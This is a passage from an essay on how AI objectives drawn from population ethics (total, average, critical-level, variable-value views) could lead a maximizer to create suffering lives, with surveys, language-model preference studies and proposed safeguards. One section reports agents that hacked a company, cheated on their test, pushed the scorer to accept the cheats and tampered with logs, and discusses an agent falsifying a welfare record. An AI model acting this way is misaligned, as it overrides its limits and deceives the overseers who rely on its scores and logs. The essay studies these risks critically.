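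Aggregation is roughly the condition that what happens to a small part of a population cannot greatly affect the population's value per person once the rest is large enough. The first condition about zero is that if welfare is positive and equal within each of two populations, the one that is both larger and better off is better. The second is that any population whose members all have the same positive welfare is better than any whose members all have the same negative welfare. The total, average and variable-value views satisfy all these conditions.

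Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, an earlier version of the paper, build the case in three steps:

1. Put a great many unaffected people at a level slightly below that of the barely good lives.
2. Add the excellent lives. The others are so numerous that the average hardly rises.
3. Add instead the terrible lives and an even greater number of barely good ones. The average now approaches the level of the barely good lives, which is higher.

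The numbers need not be large. Suppose 10,000 people live at 0.5. Adding ten lives at 100 raises the average to 0.5994. Adding ten lives at −100 together with 5,000 at 1 raises it to 0.5996, so the average view ranks that addition higher.

In a footnote, Spears and Budolfson give a case where the average view makes the worse choice and the total view does not. Ten people live at −10, and one can add either ten lives at 9 or 10,000 lives at one millionth. Adding the excellent lives raises the average to −0.5, while adding the nearly empty ones raises it to about −0.01, because the original misery is averaged over more people. If the 10,000 must come with ten lives at −100, the average is about −0.11, which is still higher than −0.5, so an average maximizer would create the ten terrible lives. A total maximizer, or a critical-level maximizer with c at 2, would create the excellent ones.

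Rank-discounted utilitarianism fails Aggregation, so the theorem does not cover it, but Spears and Budolfson show that it too can rank worse additions above better ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten people already at 200, adding one life at 1 gives a total value of about 1,173, while adding ten lives at 100 gives about 1,106. The ten added lives reduce the weight given to the people at 200, and this loss exceeds what the added lives contribute.

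Critical-level views satisfy Aggregation but neither condition about zero. Spears and Budolfson reach them by a different construction, which works the way proofs of the Sadistic Conclusion do. With c at 2, compare these two populations:

- ten lives at −100 and one at 0.5, with a value of −1,021.5
- ten lives at 100 and 2,002 at 1, with a value of −1,022

The view ranks the first higher, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the second.

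A further result extends the conclusion to small benefits for people who exist anyway. Suppose a system can either create ten lives at 100, or create ten lives at −100 and raise the welfare of everyone in a large existing population by 0.001. Under the total, average and critical-level views alike, the system should create the terrible lives once the existing population exceeds two million. The critical level makes no difference because both options add ten people. Spears and Budolfson prove that every ranking that meets some basic conditions and favors equality even minimally has an implication of this kind, and they know of no view defended in population economics that avoids it.

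They conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion cannot help anyone choose between views and that theorists should stop trying to avoid it. Their argument assumes that if the original conclusion is bad enough to disqualify a view, the version with unaffected people must be too. A defender of the average view could deny this, since on that view the value of adding people depends on who else exists. Not all economists have adopted the wider definition. Spears and Stefánsson keep the original one in their calibration paper, although Spears co-wrote both papers.

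A more practical objection to the wider definition is that two objectives can satisfy it and still differ enormously in how often they lead a maximizer to the repugnant choice. The definition requires only that some unaffected population produce the result. The total view ranks a huge, barely good population above an excellent one whatever the unaffected population is, while the average view does so only with certain unaffected populations.

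Defenders of what they call minimalist views reject the argument at an earlier step. On these views, a life's value depends only on how much suffering or frustration it contains, so happiness cannot make up for anybody's misery. No number of barely good lives can outweigh a terrible one, so the Very Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

The reply works against that conclusion but only partly against the extension to small benefits. Spears and Budolfson list negative utilitarianism, which minimizes total suffering, among the views that imply the extended version. On this view, relieving a little over a million suffering people by 0.001 each outweighs creating ten lives at −100. Minimalists answer that trading suffering against suffering is less objectionable than creating it for the sake of pleasure. Some also block this trade by giving unbearable suffering absolute priority over mild discomfort.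 But such a rule would accept any amount of barely bearable suffering to prevent one unbearable case. So a maximizer can avoid offsetting misery with happiness only if its objective assigns no value to creating happy lives, which makes it very different from the four compared here.

### Errors in the zero level

All of this assumes that the system measures welfare correctly. Suppose it overstates every life's welfare by d. A total maximizer then counts adding a life as a gain whenever the life's true welfare is above −d, so it regards suffering lives with welfare between −d and zero as worth living. A critical-level maximizer with the same error requires a true welfare above c − d, so it counts adding suffering lives as a gain only if d exceeds c.

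| Welfare overstated by | Total view | Critical-level view, c = 2 | Critical-level view, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (understated) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

The table gives the true welfare above which each objective counts a new life as a gain. The positive critical level that produces the Sadistic Conclusion also provides a margin of safety against the mass production of slightly bad lives. If a designer mistakenly sets the critical level below zero, the objective counts some bad lives as gains, and any overstatement of welfare makes this worse.

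Whether a total maximizer with such an error creates suffering again depends on the resources each life requires. In the illustration where a life at welfare w requires 1 + w² units, overstating welfare by 2 leads the maximizer to create about 947 lives at a true welfare of 0.24 instead of 500 at 1. These lives are still worth living, because lowering welfare below zero would save no resources. But in other cases, lives below zero may require fewer resources. Suppose a mind at 1 requires 2 units and a mind at −1 requires only 0.5. The maximizer would rate them at 3 and 1, or 1.5 and 2 per unit of resources, so with a budget of 1,000 units it would create 2,000 lives at −1. A critical level of 2 would prevent this, because a life rated at 1 would then count as a loss of 1.

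This error matters most for the simple minds in the earlier example. If the scale overstates welfare by 0.002, a rich mind measured at 10 still has a life well worth living, but a simple mind measured at 0.001 is actually at −0.001. So the designs that a total maximizer would be most likely to mass-produce can also be those for which the smallest error turns a good life into a bad one. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. At −0.001 each, their suffering would equal that of 10²⁰ lives at −100, if suffering can be added up in this way.

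When a system searches through more designs, the one it picks is likely to be overestimated by more. Suppose it examines 1,000 designs, all of which truly give lives at −1, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking design will typically seem to give lives at about 2.2. A total maximizer would mass-produce it, and so would a critical-level maximizer with c at 2. The margin has to cover the largest overestimate among the designs the system considers, which can be several times the typical error.

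The margin also depends on the units. If a system records every welfare level as ten times its true value, the zero level doesn't move and a total maximizer ranks populations as before, but a critical level of 2 corresponds to a true level of 0.2. No critical level protects minds that the system does not count. Sotala and Gloor describe systems that care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like them, and so ignore the suffering of their own components. A total maximizer and a critical-level maximizer that both ignored this suffering would be equally dangerous to those components.

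A designer might try to get the margin without the Sadistic Conclusion by keeping the total view and subtracting a safety allowance from every estimate. This amounts to a critical-level view. Only a critical level of exactly zero avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, so the allowance would have to match the error in the estimates exactly. A designer who is unsure where zero lies can only choose whether to err toward too large or too small an allowance.

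Placing zero too low and placing it too high are not equally dangerous. If zero is too low, the system values lives of suffering in themselves and creates them whenever doing so takes few resources. If zero is too high, the system still counts those lives as bad and creates them only to do a useful job, to prevent mediocre lives or as a by-product. But it also counts moderately good lives as losses, perhaps including most human lives.

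### Which danger is greater

The hazards differ in what sets them off and in what they produce:

| Maximizer | What triggers suffering lives | Number | Severity | Effect of overstating welfare by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Any project with more happiness than suffering | Can be a majority of those created | No limit | Lives between −d and 0 become attractive in themselves |
| Critical-level view, c above zero | A project whose lives average above c, or a forced, useful or preventive addition | Usually few in forced cases, possibly many in preventive ones | No limit, with a bias towards fewer and worse lives | Suffering lives become attractive only if d exceeds c |
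| Average view, negative background average | Any added group that is better off than the background | Can be everyone created | Group average above that of the background, with no limit for individuals | None |

People who consider the total view the safer objective can point out that a world of barely good lives has no victims, while the Sadistic Conclusion always involves at least one. A total maximizer with an accurate scale also never has a reason to prevent a life worth living merely because it is modest. *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary* describes a joint statement that Zuber and colleagues published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2021. Some signatories think the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and others think it would be no great problem if it were. For them, avoiding it would be a poor reason to accept a rule that can prefer a suffering life to several good ones.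 Spears and Budolfson's results strengthen this position, since they imply that the other rules risk the Sadistic Conclusion without fully escaping the Repugnant Conclusion.

The argument for ranking the total maximizer as the worse hazard is about how each system would behave. A total maximizer creates suffering lives as part of its normal expansion, whenever happiness elsewhere outweighs their suffering, while the cases peculiar to a critical-level maximizer require unusual options. The total maximizer also tends to create lives with welfare closer to zero, where a small error can fill all of them with suffering. Sotala and Gloor call this kind of failure "flawed realization", in which a goal gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. They warn that a slightly wrong recipe for utopia could lead to far more suffering than a goal with no connection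 to human values.

More recent work on suffering and AI also considers this type of failure. The forum authors jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that safety discussions have overlooked AI aligned with values that don't prioritize preventing suffering. Every objective in the table fits that description because it lets sufficiently large gains elsewhere outweigh any amount of suffering. But most of the dangers in this literature have nothing to do with population axiology. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* lists misuse, conflict, harmful institutions and concentrated power, any of which could cause suffering whatever view a system took of the Repugnant Conclusion.

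A rough calculation with invented probabilities can compare the two risks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a total maximizer has misplaced the zero point of welfare and will create a trillion lives at −0.5. The expected suffering is 50 billion units. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a critical-level maximizer will create lives at −50 to prevent mediocre ones, it would have to create 100 billion of them for the expected suffering to be as great. It would create that many only if there were an enormous number of mediocre lives to prevent and no gentler method worked nearly as well.

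Someone could accept these numbers and still fear the critical-level maximizer more. Sotala and Gloor mention the widespread intuition that no number of minor pains adds up to something worse than torture. On that view, a trillion lives at −0.5 might matter less than one life of agony, and a critical-level maximizer's tendency to prefer a few severe cases to many mild ones becomes a serious fault. But this argument gives the total view only limited support, because a total maximizer's by-products can be just as severe.

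If suffering adds up across lives, a modest positive critical level looks safer than the total view as long as designers cannot measure the zero level precisely, especially for simple digital minds. The advantage shrinks as measurement improves, and it reverses if the system can locate zero accurately but has no gentle way to prevent many mediocre lives. An average maximizer is harder to defend than either, because in a world where the average life is miserable, it can start creating suffering lives without any error or unusual set of options.

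## Surveys and tests: what people and AI systems prefer, and whether suffering minds could be made

Philosophers and economists wrote the formulas compared so far. A system that learned its objective from people's comparisons might follow a ranking that nobody wrote down. Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems would still apply to that ranking if it were complete. The ranking would depend on which populations people prefer, and their answers vary with how the question is asked.

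### Adding suffering people to a miserable world

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments on these preferences. The final samples totaled 4,191 people, all from the United States.

In an experiment that closely resembles Parfit's Hell Three, Caviola and colleagues asked 245 people to compare two civilizations, only one of which could come into existence. The smaller had 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The larger had 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 whose lives were less bad, at −10, −50 or −90. Everyone in the sample had accepted that a life at a negative level is not worth living. Another 237 people compared happy civilizations with the same numbers but the signs reversed.

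Some participants were told to follow their first gut reaction, and the others to think long and hard. The scale in the table runs from 1 (strongest preference for the civilization with the better average) to 7 (strongest preference for the one with the better total), and 4 means that both are equally good.

| Extra 1,000 people | Average with them | Mean answer, intuition | Mean answer, reflection |
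|---|---|---|---|
| At −10 | −55 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| At −50 | −75 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| At −90 | −95 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| At 10 | 55 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| At 50 | 75 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| At 90 | 95 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

All six means for the unhappy civilizations are significantly below 4. On average, participants thought it better for the extra suffering people to exist, even when those people were at −90 and raised the civilization's average by only 5 points.

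Reflection moved the answers slightly towards the total. Across the three unhappy comparisons, the mean rose from 2.73 to 3.03, which was not statistically significant, but the effect was significant for the happy and unhappy versions combined. The prompt to reflect was mild, since it gave participants no arguments and did not point out what their answers implied.

A more abstract question had a larger effect. Caviola and colleagues asked the same people how good or bad it is for new unhappy people to come into existence if their lives are less unhappy than the current average. The mean answer was 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), so participants now tended to call the addition bad. About 35 per cent contradicted their own answers to the concrete comparisons. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge each civilization as a whole when shown two of them, but focus on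 the newcomers when asked about adding people.

A system trained on people's answers to the concrete comparisons would therefore learn to count some suffering lives as a gain, while a system trained on the same people's answers to the abstract question would learn the opposite.

The concrete answers violate the Negative Mere Addition Principle. Caviola and colleagues call them akin to the Sadistic Conclusion, but none of their questions offered a choice between adding suffering people and adding happy ones. In the happy half of the experiment, participants preferred to leave out 1,000 people at 10, which violates the Mere Addition Principle. Franz and Spears proved that a ranking that violates this principle implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it meets their four conditions.

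### Fitting a formula to the answers

Another experiment, with 461 participants, shows roughly what a system might infer from people's answers. In one group, 213 participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with a larger civilization that had a lower average. They favoured 100,000 people at 90 over the thousand and were about indifferent when the 100,000 lived at 70. When the larger group lived at 50, they favoured the thousand, even against a billion people. The other 248 participants made the same comparisons with all the signs reversed. Their answers were similar, except that they were about indifferent between a billion people at −50 and 1,000 at −100.

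The total view cannot fit this, because a billion lives at 50 have 500,000 times as much total welfare as a thousand at 100. Nor can the average view, which would reject the 100,000 people at 90. A critical-level view would need a critical level of about 70 to fit the answers about happy lives and about −70 to fit those about unhappy lives.

A variable-value view does better. Indifference between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70 means that the factor multiplying the average rises by about 43 per cent between those two population sizes. The answers about a billion people mean that the factor has at most roughly doubled at that size. A rule whose factor grows this way reproduces both halves of the experiment.

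The same rule implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that a thousand people live at 100, and a system can add either one person at −100 or a thousand people at 10. The first addition lowers the average to 99.8, and the second lowers it to 55. The factor cannot grow by more than 43 per cent between 1,000 and 2,000 people, so the second option is worth at most as much as an average of 79 among 1,000 people, and the system would create the person at −100. Nobody in the experiment considered such a choice, but the result follows from answers that each look quite reasonable.

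But people's answers do not closely follow any single formula. In a different experiment, 789 participants compared civilizations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 blissful lives to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. None of the four views compared in the earlier sections can produce that last answer, unless someone sets the critical level above bliss. Caviola and colleagues had told participants to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources, but several still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. A system that took the answers literally would learn that very large happy populations are bad in themselves, even though participants may have been worried about overcrowding.

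Some participants may also have misunderstood the comparison. In an experiment that compared 4,000 people at 60 with 6,000 at 40, only 47 per cent correctly said that both civilizations, happy or unhappy, had the same total. The pattern of results held when Caviola and colleagues counted only the participants who got all such questions right, so bad arithmetic is less likely to explain why the average influenced people's judgments.

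#### Ranking a world and creating one

In other answers in the series, participants gave suffering extra weight. They imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some feel as if they are falling in love and the rest feel as if they are being tortured. On average, they said about 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. When the instructions described the happiness and suffering as mild and equally intense, the average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51 per cent.

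An objective learned from these answers would allow fewer by-product victims than the total view does, but still a great many. At 76 per cent, a world with 240 people in constant torment counts as worth having.

People require a much higher ratio of happy to unhappy lives when the question is about an act. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites work by Caviola and colleagues in which people were asked how many happy lives there would have to be for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for the world of lovers and torture victims. The Center argues for giving priority to suffering, so it has a reason to stress this result, but Caviola and colleagues also mention preliminary studies in which including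 a button in the question raised the ratio. They add that differences in framing could explain part of the gap.

Part of the gap may also come from people's reluctance to create a world even if they rank it as good on balance. A maximizer trained only on their rankings would not learn that reluctance. It would need examples in which people judge actions, and a score for outcomes alone may be unable to represent the reluctance.

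In two of the experiments, participants thought it good to add one person at 100 to a neutral world and bad to add one at −100. Total, average and variable-value views all imply both judgments, so a developer who trained a system on thousands of such simple comparisons couldn't tell which view it had learned, even if it predicted every answer correctly. Only cases in which the views disagree could show which one it had learned, and people's answers were least stable in those cases.

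The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper. David Reinstein, who synthesized them, calls the paper a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments in another country. The nearest cross-cultural evidence, cited in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), is a survey of general attitudes to utilitarian ideas among 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries. It did not measure judgments about population size.

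### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models forced choices and checked whether one scale of value could explain the answers. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the state of the world and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they sent each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

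From the answers, they estimated a utility for each event, with some random variation around it. The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied quantities, such as numbers of lives in different countries and years of healthy life for different people. The utility of N units of a good X often followed a logarithmic curve:

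U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where a and b are constants for that good. On such a curve, each doubling adds the same amount. Going from ten lives to twenty is worth as much as going from one million to two million.

If this curve also described numbers of suffering lives, which would need its own test, going from one victim to two would matter as much as going from one million to two million. A maximizer with that objective would have little reason to avoid adding another victim once many people were suffering, rather like the maximizer of Sider's rule in Bykvist's example. But the logarithmic fit is not a population axiology. Mazeika and colleagues asked what quantity of one good a model would trade for a quantity of another, and did not vary both how many new people would exist and how good their lives would be. They also dropped people and other entities from the well-being analysis when the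 curve fitted them poorly.

No direct test of a language model on the Repugnant or the Sadistic Conclusion seems to have appeared. One would not be hard to design. Three questions could separate the main views, with the critical level at 2:

| Choice | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people live at 10: add one life at −1 or 100 lives at 1 | 100 lives at 1 | One life at −1 | One life at −1 |
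| Ten people live at 1: add one life at −1 or 100 lives at 1 | 100 lives at 1 | 100 lives at 1 | One life at −1 |
| Ten people live at −10: add one life at −5 or nobody | Nobody | One life at −5 | Nobody |

The test would also need a version of the first two questions with a third option of adding nobody. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" forces the model to add someone, but all three views would leave the ten people at 10 as they are rather than add the suffering life. A model that picked the suffering life under that constraint might never pick it if it could add nobody.

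#### How stable the answers are

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the results. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. The estimated utilities correlated strongly across all versions, but the researchers report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

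Stable answers to reworded questions are desirable only if the meaning stays the same. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which small changes to the wording of moral scenarios changed their meaning. People adjusted their ratings, while the ratings of four language models hardly moved. In population ethics, adding a minus sign can turn a life worth living into a life of suffering, so a model that gave the same answer to "one life at 1" and "one life at −1" would look stable but would have failed to account for that change.

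Context can also change the answers. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the prompt and the persona they are assigned. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's deployment setting reshapes its preferences. If so, a system might rank populations one way when it drafts an essay and another way when it manages a data centre.

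Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the events that Mazeika and colleagues used, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and had models compare all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

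| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest of the three models did worse than the middle one, which is evidence against the idea that values simply become more coherent as models get larger. Reasoning helped every model, and it also helped people a little in Caviola and colleagues' experiments.

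Ajayi and colleagues left out 92 events that they could make stronger only by increasing a quantity. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means their results do not show whether a model's preferences stay consistent as the number of lives grows, which is what the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions are about.

A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model's preferences are incoherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, but predicting more choices among the same events is easier than predicting choices among altered ones. The paper's other finding, given in the title, is that these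 preferences fail to become incentives. A model that states a preference for a world with higher average welfare may therefore not try to bring that world about.

#### Training a model on people's rankings

Developers could still deliberately train a system to match people's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on questions outside the training set rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, which shows that a fairly simple method can move a model's choices towards a target. The experiment did not test learning from real voters, because a language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from United States census data.

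The method would copy any flaws in its target. If the citizens favoured adding suffering people to raise an average, as Caviola and colleagues' participants did, training would push the model the same way. Real citizens might notice the problem during a debate, but the simulated ones in this experiment only voted.

Other developers ask a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers that a program can act on. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce such numbers, and found that it could not. A system built this way could therefore have an incoherent objective, whatever the person thought about population ethics. Even if the numbers had been consistent, they might not have matched the person's wishes.

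Present-day chatbots probably wouldn't choose to create suffering minds. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* tested language models on utilitarian dilemmas and found that they strongly reject harming some people to help others and strongly endorse equal concern for everyone. Lay people and standard moral theories do not combine these two views to the same degree. The models' rejection of harm suggests they would refuse in the useful-station case, in which a system creates one miserable mind because that mind's work benefits others. But the dilemmas were in English and concerned people who already exist, and a model that says harm is wrong might not count creating a suffering mind as harm.

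### Agents that pursue a score

Recent evidence makes it more believable that a trained system could pursue its objective in ways its designers never wanted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on their test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

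The designers wanted to measure skill, but the agents optimized the measure itself. A developer who rewarded a system for raising a welfare statistic could similarly find that it raised the statistic without improving welfare.

The hazard might differ from the one in population ethics, because an agent whose objective is a high recorded average can falsify the record, which is usually easier than creating minds or preventing births. It would then have little reason to affect who exists or how they feel. The Sadistic Conclusion threatens people only if the agent's objective depends on the real population, or if the record is so secure that changing the population is the easiest way to change the score. Better protection against tampering could therefore make an agent with a bad population objective more dangerous, because it removes a harmless way for the agent to raise its score.

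The agents also differed from literal maximizers in that something other than the score influenced what they did. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post about the investigation quotes a case in which one agent called the plan malicious and decided not to take part. The reader notes that another agent, which had uploaded a malicious dataset, vetoed a plan to deceive people. Mazeika and colleagues did not find complete maximization in ordinary conversation either. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

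The incident therefore supports the claim that training can make a system determinedly pursue an unintended target. It gives much weaker support to the assumption, used in the arithmetic of the earlier sections, that a system will follow one formula in every situation, whatever the consequences. It also provides no evidence about how a system would rank populations.

### Whether suffering minds could be made

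A maximizer can create suffering digital minds only if computers can have experiences. The fullest survey of expert opinion is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which questioned 67 people in early 2025. The participants worked on digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The survey defined "digital minds" as computer systems capable of subjective experience.

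The median expert gave a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent probability that somebody will create them. The estimated probability that the first digital mind would be created was about 50 per cent before 2050 and 4.5 per cent before 2026.

That last date has passed, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the unlikely event occurred. Forecasters ordinarily learn from being wrong, but nobody can check these forecasts without a test for experience, and the available tests depend on disputed theories of consciousness. Someone who thinks the right kind of information processing is enough for experience may expect digital minds soon, while someone who thinks experience needs a living body may expect none. The median forecast therefore reflects how opinion is divided within the sample, rather than averaging independent measurements of the same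 thing.

The choice of experts matters for the same reason. People who think digital minds are impossible have little reason to specialize in them, so a sample that includes specialists may lean towards higher probabilities. The survey also predates more than a year of rapid progress in AI, which might change forecasts of what computers can do without changing anyone's view of what it takes to feel something.

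The experts expected the number of digital minds to grow rapidly after the first ones, partly because enough computing hardware would already exist to run many more. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, quotes Shulman and Bostrom's warning that such minds could outnumber humans relatively quickly because they would be so easy to copy. Their speed might matter as much as their number, since a mind running on fast circuits could conceivably have many lifetimes of experience within a few hours.

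Minds that run fast create a problem for any rule that counts lives. If one mind has a thousand lifetimes of experience, the average view counts it as one life, and a critical-level view subtracts the critical level once. If the same experience were split among a thousand minds, a critical-level view would subtract that level a thousand times. A critical-level maximizer would therefore have a reason to build one very long life, and if that life went badly, a single subject would bear all the suffering.

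Whether digital minds will have good or bad lives is harder to forecast than whether they will exist. The questionnaire *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* defines a takeoff as a transition to a world in which digital minds collectively have significant capacity for welfare. Minds with that capacity could have blissful lives, miserable lives, or lives with welfare close to zero. *Digital Minds* cites a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly become vast. The warning is about what copying and speed would make possible, and it includes no estimate of the probability that most digital lives would be bad.

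For this hazard, whether digital minds have positive or negative welfare matters at least as much as how many there are, because enough miserable ones could pull the background average below zero for an average maximizer.

If the sceptics are right and no computer ever feels anything, the danger is smaller but still real, because a capable system could affect how many humans and animals are born and how well they live. It could not mass-produce subjects in a data centre, so most of the cases with the largest numbers of victims would disappear. A system that wrongly believed computers could suffer might create programs that it counted as victims. This would not hurt the programs, but the system might neglect people who could really suffer.

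## Objectives designed to avoid creating suffering lives

Three choices from the earlier sections can test any proposed safeguard:

- Forced: the system must add either one life at −50 or seven lives at 1.
- Prevention: somebody else will create seven lives at 1, and the system can stop this only by creating one life at −50.
- Negative average: a hundred people live at −10, and the system can add a thousand lives at −5, ten lives at 10, or nobody.

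A critical-level maximizer with c at 10 creates the suffering life in the first two choices, and an average maximizer creates the thousand suffering lives in the third. A total maximizer passes all three tests, but it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and creates suffering lives as by-products. The proposals below try to avoid these problems.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley argues that no system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have a complete ranking of outcomes. He considers several ways of keeping one and rejects them all. He thinks it would be irresponsible to give up one of the conflicting principles while philosophers and the public disagree about which one should go. Combining total and average welfare at a fixed exchange rate fails because a rate that looks sensible today would let the total far outweigh the average once technology allowed a much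 larger population.

Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't help either, because the impossibility theorems apply to a complete ranking at every stage of its training. The people giving feedback hold the same conflicting principles, which will show up in their choices between pairs of outcomes. He also worries that learning from people who exist now could favour them over people who don't exist yet.

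Eckersley's first alternative is a partial order, a ranking that sometimes leaves two outcomes incomparable. Current training methods usually treat a supervisor's hesitation as a lack of information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. Eckersley thinks it can also mean that the supervisor is torn between aims that can't be measured on a common scale.

A designer cannot leave open only the comparison that causes trouble, because Eckersley proves that at least two of the conflicting conditions must be left uncertain. Arrhenius's theorem shows why. In his cycle of five populations, A is at least as good as B, B as C, C as D, and D as E, but E is better than A. B adds 1,500 lives at 1, while C adds one life at −1. If the designer leaves only the comparison between B and C open, the other four still imply that C is better than B, because C is at least as good as D, D is at least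 as good as E, E is better than A, and A is at least as good as B. The system therefore still ranks the population with the suffering life higher. To keep the comparison between B and C open, the designer must also leave open a second one, such as the comparison between D and E, which protects against the Repugnant Conclusion.

#### A range of critical levels

Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, examines a partial order of this kind, called critical-band utilitarianism. It has a range of critical levels instead of one, and it ranks a population at least as high as another only if every level in the range does. With a range from 0 to 10, the forced choice looks like this:

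| Option | Change in value at c = 0 | Change in value at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Add seven lives at 1 | 7 | −63 |
| Add one life at −50 | −50 | −60 |

Adding the suffering life is worse than adding nobody at every level in the range. It is incomparable with adding the seven good lives, which ranks higher at c = 0 and lower at c = 10. Nebel calls this the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, meaning that adding people with negative welfare is not always worse than adding people with positive welfare.

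The band has to start at the right place. If it ran from 3 to 10, 27 lives at 1 would count as −54 at the bottom and −243 at the top, while the life at −50 would count as −53 and −60. The life at −50 would be the smaller loss at both ends, so the full Sadistic Conclusion would return. If the band started at −5, a life at −1 would count as +4 at the bottom and −11 at the top, so the system would treat creating it as neither a definite loss nor a definite gain.

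In the negative-average test, a system with a band from 0 to 10 ranks adding the thousand suffering lives as worse than adding nobody and adding the ten happy lives as better, so it creates the happy ones. In the forced and prevention tests, its ranking doesn't determine which option to choose.

Eckersley admits that the largest difficulty with partial orders is deciding what a system should do when its options are incomparable. He suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He doesn't consider any of these ideal.

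Doing nothing works well in the prevention test, because the seven lives go ahead and nobody suffers. In the forced test, the system can't do nothing, and choosing at random would create the suffering life half the time. Asking a human requires time and a supervisor with better judgment than the system's. Better judgment isn't guaranteed, since participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments often preferred a miserable world with extra suffering people.

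The useful research station is a harder case, because its work brings 100 units of welfare to people elsewhere. It can run with one mind at −50 or seven at 1. With the band from 0 to 10, either crew is better than an empty station at every critical level, but the two crews are incomparable. A system that treats incomparable options as equally good might create the suffering mind. A system that does nothing when options are incomparable leaves the station empty, which its objective ranks below both crews. That may well be the safest behaviour, but it comes from the rule for handling incomparable options, not the objective.

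A series of choices can also lead a system to a plan it would never have chosen directly. Suppose it plans to add nobody. It can switch to adding seven lives at 1, which is incomparable with adding nobody, and then to adding one life at −50, which is incomparable with adding the seven. If it treats each change as permissible, it ends up with a plan that is definitely worse than the first. It could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has passed up and rejecting anything worse than one of them. Eckersley mentions record keeping and "regret" as possible parts of systems whose learned comparisons are sparse and unstable, but leaves the details to future work.

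John Broome objects to the band itself. The usual examples of incomparability involve two different values, as when a young man must choose between fighting for his country and caring for his mother, but adding a mildly good life seems only to add more of one value. Nebel agrees, and concludes that a difference in numbers alone does not make populations incomparable. Eckersley, however, thinks that total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering are in conflict. Someone who doubts that average welfare matters in itself has less reason to accept the incomparability.

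### Replacing the ranking with probabilities

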